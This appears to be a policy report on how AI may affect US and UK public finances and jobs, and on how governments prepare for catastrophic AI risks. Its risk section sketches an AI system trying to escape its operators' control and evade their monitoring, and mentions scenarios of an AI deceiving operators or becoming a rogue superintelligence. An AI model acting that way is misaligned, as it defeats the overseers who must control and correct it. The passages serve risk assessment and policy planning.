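To project how AI that can do office work will affect government debt, a forecaster first estimates how much work AI could do, how much of it people will give to AI, and how much more they will produce as a result. These estimates give a forecast of economic growth. The forecaster then divides the extra income between wages and profits, because governments tax them differently, and allows for changes in spending on benefits. The government borrows whatever its revenue does not cover, which adds to its debt.

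Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, model the early steps for the US economy up to 2030. A rough version of their calculation is

productivity gain ≈ wages' share of income × share of work AI can do × share of that work done with AI × gain per task

Productivity here is total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and equipment. In the middle case of three, AI can do 30 per cent of people's work by 2030, people use it for 40 per cent of that, and the gain per task is 0.45 in logarithms, or about 57 per cent. Wages are 60 per cent of income. Multiplying 0.30, 0.40, 0.45 and 0.60 gives a productivity gain of 3.2 per cent, close to the full model's 3.1 per cent. Output rises by 8.3 per cent, more than productivity does, because firms respond by investing in more equipment.

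Adoption is the least certain factor because, although anyone can test what a model can do, few people know how much of a firm's work it does. Korinek and colleagues put the share at 10 per cent in mid-2026, partly by judgement. A census survey in late 2025 found that 18 per cent of American firms used AI, but most used it for only a few tasks. For 2030, Korinek and colleagues consider shares from 20 to 60 per cent, and the productivity gain changes in proportion. How the income divides between wages and profits is nearly as uncertain, because it depends on whether firms use AI to replace workers or to help them.

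### Three cases for 2030

Korinek and colleagues do not assign probabilities to their three cases. They assume that without AI the economy would grow by 2 per cent a year, with unemployment at 3.8 per cent.

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work AI can do | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain per task | 35% | 57% | 123% |
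| Share of AI use that replaces human work | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| Output compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Wages' share of income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

Cognitive workers, defined as those in management, professional, sales and office jobs, make up about 62 per cent of American employment. In the extreme case, their pay is 11.5 per cent lower than it would have been without AI, while pay in all other jobs, such as construction and care, is about 34 per cent higher because those workers have become scarce. Total wages hardly change, so nearly all of the gain goes to the owners of capital.

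An employment ministry that watched only the unemployment rate could miss much of this. In the model, employers are fairly slow to cut pay, so many workers lose their jobs instead. If pay adjusted at once, cognitive workers in the extreme case would earn 42 per cent less than without AI, but only 2.6 per cent of them would be unemployed.

The model leaves out robotics, financial crises, and the fall in spending when many people lose their jobs. It also gives AI-assisted research very little effect by 2030, which Korinek and colleagues say is probably too low.

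Anthropic's institute published the work, and Korinek is on leave from a university to work at the company. Anthropic gains if people think its product is transformative, though citing 18 per cent unemployment among office workers would be an unusual way to promote it. A more practical concern is that the starting figure for how much work AI affects is based on the use of Claude, only one of several assistants people use at work.

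Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 American adults and fed their answers into the model. The median result was close to the substantial case, with output 8.6 per cent higher. This is evidence of what voters expect, and so of what they might accept, but it does not make the substantial case more likely.

### What faster growth does to the debt

CBO's first report on AI, which the House Budget Committee (2024) commissioned, discussed the possible effects without putting numbers on them. By February 2026, CBO assumed that AI would add 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade in businesses outside farming, which make up about three-quarters of the economy. After ten years, those businesses would be about 1 per cent more productive than without AI.

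In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) ask what would happen if AI added another 0.5 points a year for 30 years. They start from CBO's February projection that federal debt will rise from 101 per cent of GDP in 2026 to 175 per cent in 2056. CBO has since issued new projections, which change the starting point but not the arithmetic.

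If the American economy in 2056 were $100, the projected debt would be $175. The faster growth makes the economy about 16 per cent larger, or $116. If the government still owed $175, the debt would be 151 per cent of GDP. Dynan and colleagues estimate 136 per cent, 39 points below the projection, which means that the government would owe about $158. Roughly 24 of the 39 points therefore come from a larger economy and 15 from less borrowing. CBO similarly estimated in 2025 that an extra 0.5 points would leave debt at 113 per cent of GDP in 2055 instead of 156 per cent (The Irish Times, *Could AI help America out of its debt hole?*, 2025).

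A larger economy lowers the debt ratio only if government spending does not grow in proportion. Dynan and colleagues attribute 30 of the 39 points to spending that grows more slowly than the economy, and only 2 to higher revenue. The other 7 come from the combined effect of higher GDP and higher interest rates on existing debt. Spending lags partly because retirees' pensions rise with prices rather than wages, and partly because forecasting conventions let defence and other programmes shrink relative to GDP.

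Congress has not behaved like this in the past. For decades it has kept revenue, and spending outside the largest benefit programmes, roughly stable as a share of GDP. If all spending kept pace with the economy, only about 9 of the 39 points would remain, and debt would still reach about 166 per cent of GDP. Elmendorf, a former director of CBO, told Columbia Gorge News that AI can improve the budget "if no actions are taken to respond to the disruptions", but he neither expects nor recommends inaction. He would still forecast a bigger boost from AI than CBO does.

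AI could also add to government spending directly. Bove (2026), in *AI could wipe $2.2 trillion off the national debt*, reports that longer lives, a smaller workforce and an AI arms race could offset some of the savings from AI. For example, a medical breakthrough that helps people live longer could increase pension spending.

The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, has said that the only way out of debt is to grow out of it. CBO's director in effect replied that this was "probably not plausible" through growth alone. To steady the debt by itself, growth would have to reach 5 to 6 per cent, compared with the 3 per cent Bessent has in mind (Ma, 2026). Growth in Korinek and colleagues' "substantial" scenario does reach 5.4 per cent, but only in the last year their model covers.

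### When the gains go to profits

In Dynan and colleagues' most disruptive scenario, AI adds one percentage point a year to productivity growth, and after 30 years the economy is 35 per cent larger than it would otherwise have been. The unemployment rate rises by 2 percentage points, and the share of adults in the labour force falls by 4 percentage points. All the extra income goes to owners of capital in the richest fifth of households.

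Debt is then 49 points lower than projected, at 126 per cent of GDP. If the richest fifth had received the same extra income as a normal mixture of wages and profits, debt would be 94 points lower, at 81 per cent. The difference comes entirely from tax. Households in the richest fifth pay on average 25.9 per cent of their income in federal taxes, but Dynan and colleagues estimate that the government would collect only about 15 per cent of the new capital income. Tax on the returns from new equipment is very low, shareholders pay nothing on a rising share price until they sell, and their heirs may never pay tax on that gain. The 15 per cent figure is rough because it relies on guesses about tax evasion and about how much of the income would come from new investment.

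Revenue still grows in that scenario, but more slowly than the economy. It could also fall. Korinek and colleagues tested a case in which AI mostly replaces workers and makes each task only moderately more productive, while capital expands slowly. In that case, output in 2030 is 7.2 per cent higher than without AI, but total wages are lower by 4.3 per cent of GDP.

A country with $60 of wages and $40 of profits would collect $25 if it taxed wages at 35 per cent and profits at 10 per cent. With this kind of AI, wages would fall to $55.70, profits would rise to $51.50, and the country would collect about $24.60. Its economy would have grown by 7 per cent, but its government would have less money, even before paying any extra unemployment benefit. A country that buys its AI from abroad would do worse still, because some of those profits would belong to foreign companies.

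### The IMF's exercise

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) explored the same problem in December 2025 without a model. *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026) describes how about 30 IMF staff and 15 outside experts split into six groups to discuss the next five years. Every group had to assume that AI would be able to do a wide range of mental and manual tasks by the early 2030s. Some groups considered a baseline in which regulation, public resistance and shortages of skills and electricity slow adoption. Others considered a "runaway" scenario in which AI spreads quickly. They first discussed what would happen if governments changed nothing, and then what governments could do.

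Participants expected taxes on wages to raise less revenue in both scenarios, especially the runaway one. They thought higher corporate taxes would make up only part of the loss, because companies can move profits abroad and countries compete to attract companies. They also expected benefits tied to employment to work badly once fewer people had jobs. In the baseline scenario, licensing rules and unions protect older workers, so job losses fall more on the young.

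The IMF note also describes how interest rates may rise before any AI-driven growth arrives, if investors expect that growth to be rapid. For a government whose debt equals its GDP, each percentage point increase in rates would eventually add about 1 per cent of GDP to annual interest costs, as the government replaced old bonds with new ones. Barhoumi and colleagues found little sign in current interest rates that investors expected extremely rapid growth.

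The exercise produced no estimates of revenue or unemployment, so a treasury cannot use its results directly in a budget. Participants also had to assume very capable AI, so the exercise doesn't help governments plan for a future in which progress stalls. It was still a sensible use of a day, because it made economists concentrate on adoption, which they know least about, instead of arguing over what AI will be able to do.

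### The AI Economics Institute and its missing data

Britain has set up a permanent research organisation for this work, the AI Economics Institute, run jointly by the Treasury and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. According to the UK government's prospectus, *AI Economics Institute (AIEI)* (2026), the institute will gather evidence on how AI is affecting the British economy and model what could happen next. It will work with GO-Science and the Bank of England, among others.

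The main difficulty for governments preparing for changes in jobs and public finances is a lack of data on what firms do with AI. Most current estimates rely on occupational exposure, a judgement about which of a job's tasks AI might be able to do. This can identify accountants as more exposed than roofers, but it can't show whether any accountant has lost work. Surveys that ask firms whether they use AI help only a little, because an insurer would answer yes whether its staff tidy emails with a chatbot or AI agents handle most of its claims.

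The AI companies hold much better records of how people use their models, and the institute hopes to get access to some of those records. It also wants to link private data with public records. For example, if it could match firms' AI use to their payrolls, it could check whether firms that automated more later hired fewer people than similar firms.

Existing models rely on untested assumptions about how easily firms can substitute AI for workers, where displaced workers go, and how much more customers buy when prices fall. Better surveys would not fill these gaps. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme case, whether average pay rises or falls depends on how easily the supply of capital is assumed to expand. Pay is 9.7 per cent higher than without AI if the supply expands fairly easily, and 9.2 per cent lower if it does not.

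The institute does not set policy. Ministers' questions will shape its research, which should keep the work useful. But it will publish only "selected analysis", so a forecast of falling tax revenue might stay inside the Treasury. CBO publishes its forecasts whether or not Congress likes them. If the British institute did the same, outsiders could check the government's plans more easily.

### Help for people who lose their jobs

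Unemployment insurance is the easiest programme to expand, since it already exists and nobody has to prove that AI caused a job loss. American states typically pay about half of a worker's former wage, up to a cap, for 26 weeks. This suits a future in which many people lose their jobs but find new ones within months. It helps much less if entire occupations shrink, and it usually pays nothing to a graduate who never got a first job.

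Extending unemployment benefits from 26 to 52 weeks would cost little if the disruption did not come, because far fewer people would use the extra weeks. Someone who used to earn $1,000 a week receives about $13,000 over the first 26 weeks and would receive the same amount over the next 26. If unemployment rose by one percentage point, about 1.7 million people, and all of them stayed out of work for a year, the extension would cost about $22 billion. The main drawback is that some people would take longer to find a job, because people search harder as their benefits run out. States that expanded benefits in a hurry during Covid-19 made many errors and paid fraudsters, which suggests replacing the old computer systems first.

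**Wage insurance** supplements the pay of people who lose a job and take a lower-paid one. The US offered it through the Trade Adjustment Assistance programme to workers aged 50 and over who had lost their jobs because of foreign trade. It paid half the difference between the old wage and the new one for up to two years, up to a total of $10,000. Someone whose pay fell from $60,000 to $40,000 a year would have reached that limit after one year. Hyman, Kovak and Leive, whose study Dynan and colleagues cite, found that eligibility substantially raised employment and earnings in the short run. People who lost their jobs after June 2022 cannot claim because Congress let the programme lapse.

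A new version for workers displaced by AI would need rules on who qualifies. It is hard to show that imports closed a factory, and harder to show that AI, rather than a weak economy or poor management, caused a layoff. If everyone who is laid off could claim, the scheme would also cover people laid off for other reasons, and they would account for most of its cost if AI displaced few people.

**Retraining** makes sense if new jobs appear and last long enough to repay the cost of the training. American programmes have a mixed record. The better ones choose industries where local employers are hiring, screen applicants, and help trainees with practical problems during the course. A review by Katz and colleagues found that these programmes produce large and lasting gains in earnings. Training and other support under Trade Adjustment Assistance also raised earnings over the following ten years,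 though the gain had faded by the end. The better programmes would be worth having even if AI turned out to be a disappointment.

AI makes it harder to choose what to teach workers who retrain. Some participants in the IMF's exercise doubted the value of retraining because the occupations people train for may also be shrinking. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme case, the growing jobs are outside offices, so retraining a bookkeeper as a data analyst would probably be a mistake. But between 2010 and 2019, only 19 per cent of unemployed cognitive workers who found a job found it outside the cognitive occupations.

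Earlier disruptions suggest that displaced workers do badly without help. Ten years after American telephone companies replaced operators with mechanical switches, former operators tended to be in lower-paid occupations or out of work. Employment generally recovered in places that lost factories to Chinese competition in the 2000s, but almost entirely because new workers, rather than the displaced ones, took the new jobs. A government that looked only at regional employment could wrongly conclude that the displaced workers had recovered.

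None of these programmes would be enough if there were permanently too few jobs. Governments could then create public jobs, perhaps in care for children and older people, or encourage earlier retirement and shorter working weeks. In the 1930s, two American public works programmes each employed about 3 million people, out of a labour force of about 50 million. Another proposal is a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether they work or not. Paying everyone in the United States $15,000 a year would cost more than $5 trillion annually, nearly as much as all current federal spending apart from defence and interest. A government that introduced the payment as a precaution would spend this money even if the shortage of jobs never came.

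### Taxes on capital and public ownership

Higher taxes on capital would be most useful if AI moved a lot of income from wages to profits. In Dynan and colleagues' most disruptive scenario, taxing the extra profits like the rest of rich households' income would leave debt close to 81 per cent of GDP instead of 126, if the tax did not slow growth. It probably would slow growth somewhat, because investors would expect to keep less of their returns. If income never shifted to profits, a country that had already raised these taxes would have lost some investment, possibly including investment that would have raised wages. A country that raised them alone would lose more, because capital can move abroad.

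Past experience is a better guide to the gaps in these taxes than to the ideal rate. Californian billionaires pay about 0.2 per cent of their wealth a year in state income tax, according to an estimate cited by Dynan and colleagues. The legal scholar Zachary Liscow thinks existing taxes reach most of the income of the very rich. He would raise the rates of those taxes and end the exemption for inherited gains before trying anything new. Congress can also easily reverse a tax increase, and it cut taxes heavily in 2017 and 2025.

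A consumption tax would let governments wait to act until profits from AI had appeared. If AI made some shareholders extremely rich, the government could still tax them when they spent the money. Others have proposed taxing computing power or the use of AI, which would slow adoption. The IMF's participants advised against blunt "robot taxes" and preferred improving taxes on individuals' capital income.

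Governments could also own shares, through a public investment fund or accounts for each citizen. Like a capital tax, this is useful mainly if profits become a much larger part of income. Companies try hard to reduce their taxes but want to reward their shareholders, so a government that owns shares may collect more than one that relies on tax. Public ownership is also harder than a tax for a later government to reverse.

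Britain might have a stronger reason than the United States to own shares in AI companies. It imports more AI services than it exports, so much of the profit from British firms' use of AI could go to companies that Britain can't easily tax. A fund that held foreign AI shares would recover some of that profit. But the best-known AI companies have been privately held for most of the boom, and a fund that bought shares only after these companies went public could miss much of the gain.

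The cost of being wrong depends on how the government pays for the shares. If it borrows $100 billion at 4 per cent and the shares return 7 per cent, it gains about $3 billion a year. If share prices fall by 45 per cent, as in the Bank of England's crash scenario, it loses $45 billion and still owes the interest, at a time when tax revenue is also falling.

Japan's government has made a similar bet with borrowed money for decades, so the idea is at least feasible. Alaska pays its residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. Dynan and colleagues list research on the dividend among studies that found unconditional payments had modest to moderate effects on how much people work. Those payments are far too small to live on, so the research provides little evidence of what people would do if dividends replaced wages.

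### The case for acting now and the case for waiting

In July 2026, the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham organised a public statement urging preparation for AI's effects on the economy. The original release, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), reported more than 200 signatories, including 16 Nobel laureates. The statement warns that AI could bring a transformation larger than the Industrial Revolution in far less time. It asks economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study the economics of such a change and build institutions that steer AI towards complementing people.

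The statement does not recommend any tax or benefit. Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) attributed its broad support to this vagueness. Nearly 2,000 people had signed by then, from Paul Krugman on the left to Niall Ferguson on the right. The signatures show widespread concern but give ministers little to act on. Economists also disagree about jobs. In a *Wall Street Journal* survey of 16 leading economists a month earlier, half expected no net change in employment, five expected losses and three expected gains, according to beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026).

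John Cochrane of Stanford's Hoover Institution objected that the statement asked policymakers to act "before they have any idea what they're doing". He was glad nobody had tried to steer the steam engine, and blamed those who steered nuclear power for destroying it. This is a good objection to choosing the kinds of AI that companies may build. It applies much less to repairing an unemployment insurance system or finding out how firms use AI, since neither restricts what anyone can develop.

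The labour data so far support a patient approach. American productivity growth rose from 1.3 per cent a year in 2013–2019 to 2.4 per cent from 2022. Optimists gave AI some of the credit, but Philip Luck of the Center for Strategic and International Studies disagrees. Huxiu's *美国生产率增长非AI驱动，财政决策或存万亿级债务风险* (2026), a Chinese summary of Luck's analysis, explains that firms kept more workers than they needed during the pandemic and later let them go, which raised output per worker without any new technology. None of six measures of industries' exposure to AI had a statistically significant link with the productivity gains. Adjusted for how intensively firms used their workers and equipment, total factor productivity grew by only 0.07 per cent in the year to early 2026.

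Luck warns that the US government might have to borrow an extra $2.2 trillion over ten years if the recent productivity gains prove temporary. AI accounts for only a small part of that risk. CBO has allowed for only 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth from AI, and by Luck's analysis, each 0.1 points changes ten-year deficits by about $300 billion.

Waiting lets a government aim its help at problems that have appeared, but the data may not show whether a disruption is small or large until late. Korinek and colleagues' three cases stay close together until the end of 2027, so labour statistics that show little change in 2026 are consistent with all of them. If the cases began to diverge in 2028, statisticians would need time to confirm it and legislators would need longer to respond. In the extreme case, unemployment would reach 11.9 per cent by the start of 2030. American politicians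 debated the effects of Chinese imports mostly after the damage to workers and towns had become entrenched.

Dynan and colleagues suggest starting a few programmes on a small scale, such as a modern version of Trade Adjustment Assistance and modest public purchases of shares, and expanding them if the more disruptive scenarios occur. They say Congress could also pass laws now that take effect only if unemployment or profits' share of income rises above a set level. They think such precautions might cost little if the disruption never came, but have not estimated the cost.

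## How governments prepare for catastrophic risks

A government can help many people who have already lost their jobs by extending unemployment benefits, but it can do much less after a catastrophe if nobody has stocked medicines or decided who is in charge. Officials therefore keep lists of possible disasters and prepare for them. This method suits floods and power cuts, which happen often enough to study. There is no such record for catastrophes caused by AI, and Britain has so far given AI itself no likelihood rating.

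### From a possible disaster to a plan

The UK government's National Risk Register is the public version of a classified assessment. The *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) came out in July and covers 95 risks.

Officials first ask scientists, emergency planners and others which disasters could plausibly strike the country. Each risk is then assigned to the department that already deals with the subject day to day, such as the health department for a pandemic. *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), a Cabinet Office progress report, explains that this department must assess the risk and make sure plans for it exist.

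The risk's owner describes a reasonable worst case, which is the worst plausible version of the disaster after experts exclude highly unlikely extremes. The current worst case for a pandemic is an unknown disease that makes half the population ill. Officials rate the likelihood and impact of each case from 1 to 5, and independently chaired expert panels challenge the ratings.

The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) explains the scales for rating each risk's likelihood and impact. A likelihood of 1 means a chance below 0.2 per cent, 2 means up to 1 per cent, 3 up to 5 per cent, 4 up to 25 per cent, and 5 anything higher. The impact rating depends on the most severe consequences in seven areas, including human welfare, essential services and the economy. A pandemic scores 4 for likelihood and 5 for impact. Officials raised the impact of losing drinking water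 to 5 in 2026, after further analysis showed that it would disrupt essential services far more than they had thought.

Two risks with the same likelihood rating may not be equally likely. Officials rate accidents and natural hazards over five years but attacks over only two, because malicious threats change faster. A cyberattack at the top of category 3 has a 5 per cent chance of happening within two years. If the danger stays constant, its chance over five years is about 12 per cent, which would put it in category 4.

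Planners then concentrate on consequences that many disasters share. A storm, a cyberattack and an equipment failure can all cut off a hospital's electricity, and the hospital needs the same generator whatever the cause. The government also keeps national stockpiles and expert response teams that it can use in any emergency. Exercises test these preparations, and Britain has recently held its largest ever pandemic exercise.

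The method can still fail if officials choose the wrong worst case. The Cabinet Office acknowledges that this happened before Covid-19, when officials planned around influenza. They now plan for all five routes by which diseases spread.

### The American assessment

In the United States, the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 specifically addresses disasters that could set back or end civilisation. It requires the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate an assessment of these risks over the next 30 years. They must also add a strategy for protecting civilians to federal emergency plans and test it in an exercise.

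The two agencies commissioned the assessment from a research centre that RAND runs for Homeland Security. Van Abel, Yonekura and colleagues (2024) examined AI, asteroid and comet impacts, sudden and severe climate change, nuclear war, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes. They found that the overall risk had grown in recent years and would probably keep growing over the next decade. RAND noted when it announced the report that the risk from asteroids and supervolcanoes should stay constant.

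The kind of evidence available differs greatly among the six hazards. Craters and telescope surveys show roughly how often large asteroids hit the Earth. For AI, the researchers had to reason about how it might cause a catastrophe. It could make nuclear war or a pandemic more likely, damage the environment, disrupt governments and infrastructure, or take important decisions away from people. An estimate based on this reasoning can be useful, but it deserves less confidence than one based on craters and surveys.

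The Act calls for a new assessment only every ten years. That is frequent enough for supervolcanoes, but AI has changed enormously in the two years since RAND's report.

### Disasters that have never happened

A long run without a disaster is weak evidence about a rare one. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. If the chance of nuclear war were 3.7 per cent a year, or about 17 per cent over five years, the world would still have had a 5 per cent chance of getting through 80 years without one. The record alone therefore cannot rule out a risk that high or one close to zero. On the British scale, it is compatible with any likelihood rating from 1 to 4.

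Capable AI agents have existed for only a few years, so their record rules out almost nothing. That record also comes from older systems, and future systems may behave differently.

Engineers face a similar problem with nuclear reactors, since few have melted down. They use probabilistic risk assessment, which divides an accident into steps, estimates the chance of each, and combines the results. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) proposes using this method for general-purpose AI. The paper argues that current assessments often test for a few selected dangers, leave their assumptions undocumented, and make no serious attempt to cover other ways AI could do harm.

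In a hypothetical example, an AI system has a 10 per cent chance of trying to escape its operators' control, a 20 per cent chance of getting past their monitoring if it tries, and a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if it gets out. Multiplying the three gives 0.1 per cent, the lowest British category. If each estimate is too low by a factor of three, the true figure is 2.7 per cent, 27 times as high and two categories up. Reactor engineers can narrow such errors by testing valves and pumps thousands of times, but nobody can repeatedly test whether an escaped AI system would cause a catastrophe.

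The calculation is still worth doing, because it shows people where they disagree. Two experts whose totals differ widely may agree about the first two steps and differ only on how much damage an escaped system could do. A ministry could then fund research on that step.

Two features of the British method make unprecedented dangers harder to handle. Officials leave out "highly unlikely extremes" when they write a worst case, but experts disagree about which AI outcomes are highly unlikely, so the choice of what to leave out can determine the result. The impact scale also stops at 5, which a failure of the water supply already scores, so human extinction could score no higher.

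### Where AI appears in the British lists

AI first appeared in the register in 2023, when the government described its risks as both chronic and acute, according to Tech Monitor. An acute risk is a sudden event that needs an emergency response, such as a fire or a terrorist attack, while a chronic risk does damage gradually over many years. The guide to the 2026 register gives AI as an example of a chronic risk, alongside climate change and antimicrobial resistance.

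The UK government covers chronic risks in a separate publication, the *Chronic Risks Analysis* of July 2025, which describes 26 of them. It gives no probabilities, on the grounds that they work less well for long-lasting problems that spread through many systems. The AI entry discusses bias, disinformation, lost jobs and tax revenue, an arms race, and criminals using AI for fraud or cyberattacks. It also notes that AI might help someone design a biological weapon, but it does not discuss people losing control of an AI system.

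Treating AI as a chronic risk makes sense for jobs and disinformation, but less sense for an AI system that suddenly escapes its operators' control, which would be an emergency by the government's own definition. Officials partly deal with this by considering how AI makes acute risks worse. The 2026 register has new entries for cyberattacks on water and data infrastructure, and according to the guide, AI makes cyberattacks faster and easier to launch. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* lists police systems among the other new targets.

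In February 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether the next register would include loss of control over AI. The Cabinet Office minister, Dan Jarvis (2026), replied in a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, that the technology department keeps a separate AI risk register that includes it. Asked in another question how departments coordinate their preparations for loss of control, the technology minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), described research by the AI Security Institute and a fund of up to £27 million for work on making AI behave as intended, in an answer also headed *Artificial Intelligence*. Both are worthwhile, but neither is an emergency plan, and Narayan did not name a body that coordinates one.

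The government expects to publish its next analysis of chronic risks before the end of this Parliament, which could be as late as 2029. A department responsible for an acute AI risk would have to describe a worst-case scenario, specify who could order a system to be shut down, and rehearse the shutdown. It could do this without determining how likely the scenario was.

### Nanomachines and nanoparticles

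Officials have had to judge an unprecedented danger from a new technology before. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler described molecule-sized machines that could copy themselves, and warned that they might escape and consume the living world. Newspapers called this "grey goo". By 2003 the idea had attracted enough attention that the British government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to study nanotechnology, which works with materials at the scale of billionths of a metre.

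The academies' report, *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (2004), treated grey goo as a technical question. They looked for evidence that anyone knew how to build a self-replicating nanomachine, or that any laboratory was trying to. They found none, and concluded that regulators should concentrate on more immediate hazards.

The main concern was nanoparticles, which manufacturers were already putting into products such as sunscreen. A substance can behave differently as very small particles because much more of it is exposed. A cube with one-centimetre sides has a surface area of 6 square centimetres, but the same material divided into 10-nanometre cubes has a total surface area of 600 square metres. Chemical law at the time generally did not treat nanoparticles of an existing substance as a new substance, so a company could use them without new safety tests.

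The academies recommended closing that gap. They also wanted an independent scientific committee to assess nanoparticles before companies used them in consumer products. They called for a ban on releasing nanoparticles to clean up polluted land until research showed that the benefits outweighed the risks, and asked the government to commission reviews of progress after two and five years.

The nearer hazard did deserve attention. In 2008 researchers reported that long carbon nanotubes, which are tiny fibres, caused damage like that from asbestos when injected into the abdomens of mice. The British government was slow to act, and in 2007 its own Council for Science and Technology criticised it for funding too little safety research. The European Union did not add specific requirements for nanomaterials to its main chemicals law until 2020.

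The academies' reasons for dismissing grey goo suggest that governments should check whether anyone can build a dangerous technology and whether anyone is trying to. They don't support the broader claim, sometimes made by citing grey goo, that governments should ignore distant catastrophes and deal with present harms. The check gives a different result for AI, because leading companies are openly trying to build systems that can do AI research and already use AI for a growing share of that work. It is unclear whether such systems would be catastrophic, but a ministry could not dismiss them for the reasons the academies dismissed grey goo.

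### The year 2000 computer problem

The year 2000 problem arose because programmers had stored years as two digits to save memory, so many computers would read "00" as 1900. A pension system might calculate that someone born in 1935 was minus 35 years old. Everyone accepted that the fault existed, but people disagreed about how much would break. Gartner estimated that repairs would cost between $300 billion and $600 billion worldwide, and the US Department of Commerce put American spending at about $100 billion.

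The Y2K bug caused few problems on 1 January 2000. A US Senate committee concluded in *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) that computer repairs had averted a crisis, but the economist John Quiggin argued in *The Y2K scare* (2005) that most of the money spent on them was wasted. The small number of problems doesn't show who was right, because it is what we would expect in either case.

If Y2K repairs had prevented a disaster, countries that skipped most of them should have suffered one. Italy and Russia started late and spent far less than the United States, and the US State Department was worried enough to offer embassy staff in Russia and three of its neighbours an early flight home. Yet those countries, like the United States, had few serious failures, and so did the many small businesses that had done nothing. Some governments had also begun financial years in April 1999 that ran into 2000, and their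 accounting systems had mostly kept working.

Defenders of America's high spending on the Y2K bug have good explanations for why countries that spent less were also safe. Russia relied less on computers. Italy used a lot of software that American companies had already repaired, and countries that started late could learn which checks others had found pointless. American spending therefore helped make it safe for other countries to spend less.

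Organisations had also found real faults by setting their computers' clocks forward, but they missed some. In 2000, a hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, so 154 of them were wrongly told that they had a low risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

Repairs to widely used software and critical systems probably prevented serious trouble, but the last and most expensive rounds of checking in cautious countries probably achieved little. Quiggin blames the excess partly on incentives, because managers would have been in trouble if their computers failed but not if they overspent.

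Quiggin thought organisations should have repaired their most important systems and fixed the rest only if they failed. This makes sense for a payroll program, which someone can correct the next day. It doesn't help with irreversible failures, so it would work for an AI agent that sends the wrong invoices but not for one that helps release a virus.

The dispute has lasted partly because few organisations kept good records of what their unrepaired computers would have done. AI developers could avoid this by testing each model with and without its safeguards and keeping both results. If nothing went wrong, a government would have some evidence about whether the safeguards were the reason.

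### Canada's security exercise

Canada has used scenarios instead of ratings to try to think through AI catastrophes. On 26 March 2025, the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister, and the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a think tank, gathered about 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives in Ottawa for a day. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, describes five futures for 2030 that differ in how capable AI is, whether people can control it, and how many organisations have the best systems.

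| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Main danger | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI stall | About as capable as in 2025, and easier to control | Misuse by criminals and terrorists | Promote adoption and strengthen cyber defences |
| Precarious precipice | Advanced, but short of AGI | People gradually stop making the decisions | Manage disruption and coordinate regulation |
| Hypercompetition | Two or more superintelligences under human control | Extremely fast war | Cooperate to reduce the risk of conflict |
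| Hyperpower | One superintelligence under human control | Global tyranny | Cooperate so that it serves everyone |
| Rogue superintelligence | One or more that nobody controls | Human extinction | Cooperate to prevent its development |

The exercise usefully separated dangers that people often treat as one. GO-Science's Take-Off scenario combines an arms race with a system that deceives its operators, whereas the Canadian set has a separate scenario for each. This matters because a measure against one danger can increase another. For example, putting all advanced AI development into a single secure project would end the race between companies but give whoever ran it the power that makes the hyperpower scenario frightening.

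Cass-Beggs and da Mota conclude that governments must start preparing now for a full range of futures, including superintelligence within five years. Their one-day workshop with thirty participants is weak support for that timing. Three of the five scenarios contain superintelligence, and the organisers chose them to illustrate neglected dangers, not because they were likely. People who spend a day on such scenarios will probably decide they deserve attention. The report's better argument for preparing is that AI is progressing quickly and many credible scientists take the possibility seriously.

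Some of the report's recommendations are far-reaching. It proposes that no one anywhere should develop AGI or superintelligence until a legitimate process has found the global risk tolerable, and that countries should limit AI in key military decisions. Canada has not adopted these proposals as policy.

### A government's own evidence

Most of what governments know about the best AI models comes from the companies that make them. Britain set up the AI Security Institute partly to change that. It is part of the technology department, employs its own researchers, and tests models for dangerous abilities. A minister told the House of Lords in June 2026 that the institute was one of only a handful of organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

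On 30 November the institute published its two directors' *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes the main points. The directors think AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, though they "remain highly uncertain". They wrote that "current safety techniques have significant limitations", and that no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for much more capable systems. They think AI that improves itself without human involvement has come a lot closer in recent months.

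The directors warn only that there is no evidence that a safety method will work, and they do not claim to have evidence that it will fail. Regulators would still consider the same lack of evidence enough to keep an aircraft on the ground.

The institute has no AI product to sell, so its judgement is more credible than a developer's. It still has some stake in how serious the risks appear, because a research body gains funding and influence when ministers are worried. The latest Budget put another £500 million into AI testing, cyber defences and related protection. The institute also depends on companies' goodwill, because no British law requires developers to hand over models before release, and Burnham has only asked companies to be transparent.

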